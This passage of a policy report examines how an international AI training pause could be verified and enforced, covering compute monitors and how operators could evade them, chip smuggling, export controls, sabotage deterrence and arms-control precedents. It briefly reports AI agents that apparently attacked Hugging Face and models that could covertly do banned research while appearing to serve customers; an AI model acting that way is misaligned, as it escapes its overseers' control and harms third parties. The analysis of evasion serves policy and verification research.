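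If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many sensors at once. Nobody will know how well this works until someone tests it on a large cluster serving many customers. Even on a single chip, comparing work with a reference that Kimpson recorded in a few minutes on one day produced false alarms for 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

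The method can also fail unnoticed. When training made up about 5% of the sample used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. An operator could therefore hide training by tampering with that sample, and the monitor would still appear to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with known training. But the monitor could pass an easy test and still miss training that looked more like permitted work. Even a genuine alarm would not prove a violation, because the monitor reacts to any undeclared work, including work unrelated to AI.

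### Recomputing the work

Power sensors show roughly what kind of work a chip is doing. To find out exactly what it computed, inspectors could repeat some of the work. The operator would declare everything its chips had done and keep the inputs and results. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of the declared tasks on a computer that both sides trusted. If 1% of the declared tasks were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

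Even when an operator has complied, a rerun will not match the original exactly because chips can round numbers in slightly different ways, so inspectors need to know how much difference to allow. *DiFR* (2025) offers two tests for inference. One compares the words a model produces and reliably detects a wrongly configured model using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output. The other compares the model's internal values and can detect small changes from a single token, but it requires the operator to record more than the text.

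Neither test would reveal work that the operator had left out of its declaration. To detect such work, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors add up how much computing the declared work needed and compare the total with an estimate, from power meters, of how much the chips had done. A large gap would suggest hidden work. Small gaps would be hard to interpret, because power use gives only an approximate measure of computing.

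Network taps could provide another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would intercept every connection between a data centre and the outside world and compute a short fingerprint of the traffic. The operator would store the traffic, and inspectors could later ask to see some of it and use the fingerprint to tell whether anyone had altered it. This would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not directly prevent the training. Taps between the chips would be better at detecting secret training.

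It might also be possible to make training impractical by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that only run one need to exchange very little. Scher describes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 64 chips, with slow connections between the groups. This would stop working if researchers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research on that.

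Baker and colleagues think that such methods, combined with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, could eventually make states confident that others were complying. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical methods until much more research and testing has been done. Their analysis covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, so a run just above the draft's limit might be too small for their proposed system to cover.

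Some of the testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering company's own pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are better evidence than a developer's own demonstration. Both power-sensor experiments used a chip hosted by Amodo, so even the independent results come from very similar equipment. A rack holds dozens of chips, while a frontier data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands.

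### What researchers are working on

Scher calls the ban on research one of the plan's weak points because compliance looks hard to verify. A small group could develop an algorithm on ordinary computers, without the cooling towers that can reveal a data center.

The draft's methods rely on there being few people who can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on the banned subjects and track where they were employed. They would also place auditors in organisations where legal research was difficult to separate from banned research.

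Inspectors could also look for signs of banned research in the permitted training runs, because medium-sized runs could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method that worked unusually well would probably mean that someone had been doing banned research. But a government with such a method would be unlikely to use it in a run that foreigners were inspecting.

Interviews work only if people cannot lie convincingly, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 63% with 100 people and 10% with ten. A government would choose people it trusted, so the real chances could be much lower. The draft forbids retaliation and promises asylum for whistleblowers and their families, but the government they accused could stop them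 from leaving.

AI could make the ban harder to verify. Inference would remain legal, so a model capable of research could work on better algorithms while its chips appeared to be serving customers. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. But if Amodei is right that AI is now increasingly able to build its successors, inspectors would have to know what permitted models were working on. Power sensors cannot detect this, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to check than training.

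### Auditors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for better sensors or chips to verify compliance. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which auditors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but not change anything. Most of this information already exists because the companies log experiments and computing jobs for their own use. Auditors could use AI to search the records, then investigate anything suspicious themselves.

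Auditors could cover some of what hardware methods miss. An auditor who can read a company's code and messages has a reasonable chance of noticing banned research. Auditors could also check more detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on AI research without supervision. Audits would be quick to set up, so they suit an agreement that governments make in an emergency.

However, the auditors would depend on records from which even the company can't always tell what its AI systems have done. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese auditor reading the same logs might not have found out any sooner.

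A secret state project would be harder to detect. If Beijing or Washington moved 50 trusted researchers and several thousand chips to a military base, foreign auditors at the companies might notice that the researchers had left, but would learn nothing about their work. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared projects, and using satellite images and electricity data as an additional precaution. Like the draft treaty, the plan therefore requires knowing where the chips are.

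Production records would have to be very complete. If they accounted for 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, about 200,000 would still be unaccounted for, more than twice as many as a secret attempt to match Grok 4 in six months would need. A single site of that size would be visible from space, and splitting the work among many small sites would slow it down and involve more people who might reveal it. So a government would struggle to hide a project meant to overtake the frontier, at least while frontier models need tens of thousands of chips. It could hide a project of a few hundred chips much more easily.

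People disagree about whether verification is ready partly because they have different agreements in mind. AI Frontiers describes a slowdown among the leading developers, which it says could allow several years to build better tools. Auditors and chip records could well be enough to verify that slowdown. MIRI's draft agreement would require detecting much smaller violations, possibly for decades, which existing methods cannot do.

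### What inspectors would see

Inspectors might see an AI company's most valuable secret, its models' weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors might also see training methods, customers' data and military work.

AI Frontiers plays down this risk because it expects rivals to obtain most secrets anyway. Employees already move between companies and publish their research, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into computers. Yet American models have stayed months ahead of Chinese ones. That could be because China lacks chips rather than knowledge, but it could also mean that theft is slower and less complete than the article assumes. Auditors with permission to read every code repository would learn far more than most spies, and the leading country would have more to lose. If the agreement later collapsed,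 the auditors would still know what they had read.

The draft would let inspectors examine data and code only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and forbid them from taking away data or storage devices. These rules would protect weights, which are far too large to memorise, better than they would protect a training method that an expert could describe in a few sentences.

Technical methods could verify compliance while revealing less. The two sides would agree on a narrow claim, for instance that a group of chips is running only inference, and design a system that confirms it while withholding everything else, including model weights and customer data. Amodo calls this structured transparency. A company's declared computations could be rerun on a small cluster that both countries guard, so that the company's data never leave the cluster. But the company would have to trust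 that the cluster was not leaking its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had rigged it to approve false declarations. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved problem.

Even a simple sensor can reveal more than whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design and weights of AI models. An American company would therefore have good reason to object to a Chinese sensor on its chips unless its own engineers could examine the device and restrict what data left the building. Beijing would have the same objection to American sensors.

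Military sites are the most sensitive. The register of clusters would show each government where the other's large computing facilities are, which would give it a list of targets in a war. The technical body could not withhold any part of the register from Washington or Beijing.

The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other countries may consider special treatment unfair. Special treatment would also weaken inspection where a government would be most likely to hide a banned project.

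If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off and let inspectors check that they stayed off. This would reveal little about what the chips had been used for, but the armed forces would lose the use of them.

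## Whether a pause could be enforced: the evidence from chip export controls

Enforcing a pause would require governments to stop violations as well as find them. The closest real test of whether they can is the American attempt, since October 2022, to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. The controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, but smugglers have probably brought several hundred thousand banned chips into the country, and Chinese companies have rented even more in data centres abroad.

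### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI averaged the results of two methods. The first adds up the chips publicly alleged to have left legal supply chains, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of the trade comes to light, with a median of 25%, a guess that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds chips that bypass those sellers. It gives about 700,000.

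These results are close, but the methods use some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips. Two cases also make up about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations Epoch AI lists. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

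Other estimates are of a similar size. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices can also classify or value the same goods differently.

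A leak of this size matters much more for a strict pause than for the existing controls. If 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate ended up in one hidden cluster, those 6,600 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than five days.

American enforcement has been slow, and politics has interfered with it. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials in charge. The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the company's links to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Governments enforcing a pause would face similar lobbying from their own companies.

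### Rented chips and the November rule

Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, equal to 1.2 million H100s. These figures are rough, since in April ChinaTalk put rented chips' share of total computing power at more than a third.

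The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, released a rule against this practice on 16 November that took effect three days later. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will rent "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 H100s, which would need 38 days to reach MIRI's limit.

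The rule also covers chips already in place. Operators who were renting them to Chinese companies before November must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a licence, because American officials think smugglers are particularly likely to divert chips from those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month. A third set of changes makes it harder for factories such as TSMC's to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers without American approval.

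The rule has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the department to address this. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see online. The operator of the two largest Malaysian sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials accepted the company's word about how it used the chips, much of the rented computing power could escape the rule.

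Companies may also challenge the bureau's position in court. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its control, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale. It had asked Congress to extend its powers, which suggests it doubted that it already had them. Yet it now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023 (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

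In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would set back the growth of China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month as of the end of 2028. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, officials would therefore have to stop about half of the rented computing power. These estimates are for computing power, and the delay to Chinese AI models could be shorter.

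*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports some early signs of an effect. A person familiar with the Chinese company Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is also late, but it was due in November, so a rule that began on 19 November can hardly have caused most of the delay so far.

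The owner of rented chips can switch them off, which is an advantage for enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists similar arguments for not restricting foreign rentals, including that they let Washington see what Chinese companies are doing and keep leverage for later. A pause would be easier to enforce if a possible violator rented its chips from a country that supported the agreement, but for the same reason Beijing would not want to depend on rented chips.

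### Changes of policy

American policy on which chips China may buy has changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier controls. In April 2025, Washington required a licence to sell it to China, then relaxed the restriction in July. During those few months, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China. After Washington relaxed its restriction, Beijing restricted imports of the H20.

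Since January 2026, the United States has also considered applications to sell China the more powerful H200. Sellers must show that the sales will not leave American buyers short of chips, and Chinese customers must submit the chips for independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. But when ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, the bureau returned the applications without a decision.

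Each of these decisions had its own commercial or diplomatic reasons, but together they show how hard it is to maintain a limit when selling more chips is profitable.

### What the controls slowed

The controls have probably had their largest effect on the number of advanced chips China can obtain. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in support of the controls, cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, which are among Nvidia's newest chips. The corresponding American figure is 6.89 million. Not all of that difference is due to the controls, because China was already behind in chip-making in 2022, partly because it lacked ASML's best machines.

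Rhodium has modelled how much difference future enforcement could make. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington stops foreign rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Ratio of American to Chinese computing power | Looser controls | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
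| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

By 2030, the effect of the controls will depend as much on Chinese chip factories as on American officials. They also give China a stronger reason to build those factories. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the day after the November rule came out, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

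The controls have done less to hold back Chinese AI models, which remain only months behind American ones. One reason may be distillation, which does not require buying controlled chips. Lin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said they had disrupted unauthorised attempts to distil their models, which they linked to Moonshot and other Chinese developers. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's design. Under a joint pause, developers would have no newer models to copy, but better training methods could still spread.

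Some Americans see strict controls as a partial substitute for an agreement. According to Rhodium, they argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too, and that controls could bring that about without Beijing's consent. Judging by the table, this would work for a few years at most if Chinese chip production grew quickly. The controls might also make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement.

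### Why a pause would be a different test

Today's chip smuggling makes a pause look harder to enforce than it would be if Beijing supported it. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has banned from export, so sellers can advertise them online and Chinese police have no reason to intervene. If Beijing supported a pause, Chinese customs officers and police would also be looking for undeclared chips, and a broker who now risks arrest only abroad could go to prison at home.

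But if Beijing signed a pause and secretly broke it, it would have advantages over today's smugglers. It could take chips from its own factories, hide them on military land and silence anyone who asked about them. The record of the export controls is therefore most useful for judging violations that a government doesn't want, such as a company buying unregistered chips.

Export controls and a strict cap on training also have different aims. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, so Washington can tolerate some smuggling, and it has sometimes allowed China to buy weaker chips. The cap would fail if even one banned training run took place on a hidden cluster. The United States and China could learn more about how such a cap would work by agreeing to prosecute chip smugglers together and seeing whether the grey market shrank.

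### Penalties for a violator

Under MIRI's draft, except in an emergency, governments would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by force.

In the November rule, the bureau already threatens some of the milder penalties. It says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them, require more licences to send them chips or blacklist their companies. Malaysia and Thailand have strong reasons to give in to this pressure. The United States and China can better resist it, because each can retaliate against the other.

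The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. This mutual dependence could discourage cheating on a pause agreement, since each country would have something to withhold from a violator. But a government that imposed such a penalty would have to expect retaliation, so it might ignore a small violation.

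Sanctions may also come too late. A training run of Grok 4's estimated size would take about five months with 100,000 H100s, but about two weeks with a million. Governments would have to agree on the penalties in advance and apply them almost automatically. Even then, a government that expected to win the race might accept a few months of economic damage.

Disabling the chips remotely would be a faster penalty. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless an outside authority regularly renews a digital permit. No one has yet built a version that could resist tampering by a capable state, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want the other to be able to shut down its data centres.

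### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, argues that states can restrain each other without a treaty. A state with sole control of superintelligence, they write, could dominate all others, while one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop any state from building it alone. They could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on its data centres or power plants, and finally to missiles. Since every government can foresee this, all should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

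They reject a voluntary moratorium for three reasons. Armed forces want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a halt when they appear. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. And they expect some states to break their promises unless there is a threat of force.

The first objection is about what governments want, and the American and Chinese military plans give it some support. The other two objections apply to a treaty without inspections or penalties, but MIRI's draft has both. The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues also requires much of what a treaty needs, since a government cannot sabotage a project it has not found. The main difference is that their plan would let both countries keep developing AI until one felt threatened enough to attack.

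It is not clear how either government would recognise that moment. AI development is gradual, unlike a missile launch, which is a single, visible event. Rhodium describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as a spectrum rather than a threshold. Outsiders could easily mistake it for ordinary work for customers. A government that waited for proof could act too late, but if it attacked on suspicion, it might hit an ordinary business. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to observe, but the two countries would have to agree on it first, so they would again need something like a treaty.

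Even if the threshold were visible, the other side might not believe the threat. Suppose Beijing thinks an American project has a 20% chance of giving the United States permanent dominance, and considers a war ten times as bad as that dominance. An attack certain to stop the project would then be worthwhile only if it had less than a 2% chance of causing a war. If Beijing thought dominance was as bad as a war, it could accept a risk of up to 20%. The threat is therefore more believable the more a government fears losing the race, and American officials would have to guess how much Beijing does.

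Less violent attacks carry less risk but may achieve less. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have created, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. They may also mistake secret sabotage for an ordinary fault, in which case it would not deter them. Destroying data centres would be harder to reverse, but US computing power is spread over many sites, and copies of a model's weights could survive elsewhere. This is partly why the RAND researcher cited earlier doubts that either country could make a credible threat without nuclear weapons.

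Sabotage could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Data centres that train AI may also serve banks and hospitals, and an attack on a power plant would affect everyone who relied on it. If runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing could mistake the accident for an American attack and strike back before anyone had found the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would respond, which could reduce deaths and some of the confusion. But governments that expected attacks would have a reason to hide and scatter their chips, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

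Force would be somewhat easier to justify under a treaty, because the violator would have accepted the limit and the penalties, and inspectors could publish their findings. Attacking a nuclear power would still be dangerous, so enforcement against the United States or China would have to rely mostly on milder penalties.

### Containing countries outside the agreement

Another common objection is that a pause would fail because some country would refuse to join. Scher and colleagues reply that a coalition of the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips could contain those that stayed out. Its members would stop selling them chips and chip-making machines, sanction any that tried to build frontier AI and, as a last resort, use force.

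China's experience gives this argument some support. It has spent many billions of dollars on its own chip industry, but its output of advanced AI chips, measured by computing power, is still only a few percent of that of the United States. A country without such an industry would be much further behind if both powers refused to supply it. But the coalition would need China as a member, because otherwise China could sell Huawei's chips to other non-members. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, 62,000 of them could reach MIRI's limit in half a day.

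The coalition would also have to deal with chips that non-members already own. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so the agreement would cover most of it. The remaining 10% is probably too little to overtake the frontier quickly, but it is far more than a training run at MIRI's limit requires. Containment could therefore protect a cap near today's frontier much better than MIRI's cap. The coalition's members would have to keep refusing profitable sales for as long as the cap lasted.

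## What arms control history shows

Washington imposes its export controls on China, whereas a pause agreement would require both countries to limit themselves. Rivals have tried to agree on such limits for battleships, nuclear tests and biological weapons, and have failed more often than not.

### Why rivals rarely limit their weapons

An arms race is expensive and may leave the balance of power about where it was, so both sides could gain by agreeing not to have one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because states refuse inspections thorough enough to prove compliance, since these can also reveal military weaknesses. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state could remove this fear by accepting unrestricted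 inspections.

In their model, one state might arm secretly while a rival watches it. The rival rewards the state for complying and withdraws the reward if it finds a violation. Leaving aside the cost of arming and the lower value of later gains, the agreement deters cheating if

λ + d(1 − λ) ≥ λG/S

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and S is the total benefit of having the agreement. Suppose λ is 10%. If G is five times S, inspectors need at least a 44% chance of catching the attempt. If G is eight times S, they need 78%.

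Inspections can also reveal too much. If inspectors would learn enough that the rival may do better by attacking or building its own weapons than by keeping the agreement, the inspected state won't let them in. An agreement is possible only if the minimum inspection one side needs is no more than the other can safely allow.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This bears on a common objection to a pause, that superintelligence would be too great a prize to give up. But the result holds only if inspections can be made almost perfect. The model also assumes that weapons use up resources and only affect how the two states divide a fixed amount of value, whereas frontier AI can make its owner richer even without a rival.

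Iraq shows how badly the trade-off between verification and security can turn out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. Saddam also lived in them, and he had reason to fear inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States led an invasion in 2003. A government that turned inspectors away from an AI data centre might likewise be protecting something other than a banned training run.

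Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard where spies could see it. They could not agree on limits for armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

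The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections because the missiles it banned were mobile and satellites could miss them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on closer monitoring of a single missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Engineers working on AI verification are looking for a similar way to detect banned activity without revealing the details of permitted activity.

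Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons, their closest example to AI, to be harder to limit without inspections than warships, because warships are large and look different from civilian vessels. They do not discuss AI itself. Frontier training falls somewhere between cyber weapons and warships, since a large data centre is easy to see but it is hard to tell from outside what the computers are doing.

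Better sensors could reduce the need for inspectors, as satellites did in the Cold War. But Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the AI tools used to analyse inspection data could also extract more secrets from it. For example, a record of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Governments might then share less data as the tools improved, leaving inspectors no more certain than before.

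### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* which technologies make this trade-off worst. They compare 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
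| Military version hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements, some with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". It includes anti-satellite weapons, and talks on these failed in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that.

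Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. They expect military AI to differ from civilian AI mainly in its code, so inspectors would have to examine that code. Since armed forces and companies will use AI so widely, these inspections could expose many other secrets. In a chapter for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the same reason. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies form a "cartel" that required military AI to carry digital markings or run on separate hardware. This would make AI weapons easier to identify, but it would not slow development.

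Their argument is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A cap on training compute would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman note that in the 1920s the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to count military ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have done far too much harm to the civilian economy. A cap on AI training would also be easier to check, and would also do some economic harm. Inspectors might still see commercial and military secrets, so Daley places frontier computing between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is not.

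The dead-zone verdict on AI is also a prediction rather than a finding. Vaynman and Volpe expect armed forces to use AI only to improve other weapons, and their data leave out technologies used that way. Only five technologies in the data are in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, has a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty as support for their theory because it lacks proper verification. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

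Governments can also make a technology easier to check. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, but they agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because armed forces had moved their missiles into buried silos while space agencies still launched from open pads. If that is why the later talks succeeded, governments could prepare for an AI agreement by training models and serving customers in separate data centres.

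### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The officials behind the idea had concluded that inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a government could divert material from a legal one. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would itself be a violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires governments to declare all large clusters of chips for a similar reason.

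Washington feared giving up its bombs and then discovering that the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch therefore wanted the controls to be working before the United States disarmed, and he wanted no country to have a veto over punishments. Moscow feared that the Americans would keep their bombs and expertise during the transition while foreign inspectors surveyed Soviet territory. It also expected states friendly to Washington to dominate the authority. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months.

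Neither side accepted the order of steps the other proposed. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

This case is the closest parallel here to the fear in Beijing that a pause would leave China permanently behind. It also shows how the order of concessions can block an agreement even when both governments say they want the same result. The same problem would arise if the United States offered to relax chip controls only after China had stopped training.

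Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already made the bomb an urgent priority, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any arrangement that denied it to him. If they are right, the obstacle was his interest in having the bomb rather than the terms he was offered. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that rivals must be willing to make a deal before the details of verification can matter.

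### The test moratorium and the Partial Test Ban

The closest precedent for a short AI pause is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in autumn 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. It lasted almost three years, even though they had no treaty, inspectors or agreed end date.

Nobody could hide a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris and instruments could detect the pressure wave. Small underground tests were harder to detect. During the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, which the US government did not count as tests. Governments in an AI pause would face similar arguments over experiments just below the limit.

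The halt in nuclear testing weakened before it ended. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

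Each government could see that the other had stopped testing, but not whether it was preparing to start again. During an AI pause, a government could buy chips, build data centres and write training software, then begin a very large training run the day it withdrew. To prevent this, an agreement would have to limit preparations or keep both sides about equally ready to resume.

The negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests depended partly on the number of inspections. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year in early 1963, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans feared missing a violation, and the Soviets feared that inspectors would be spies. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was prepared to accept, since the science didn't dictate either one.

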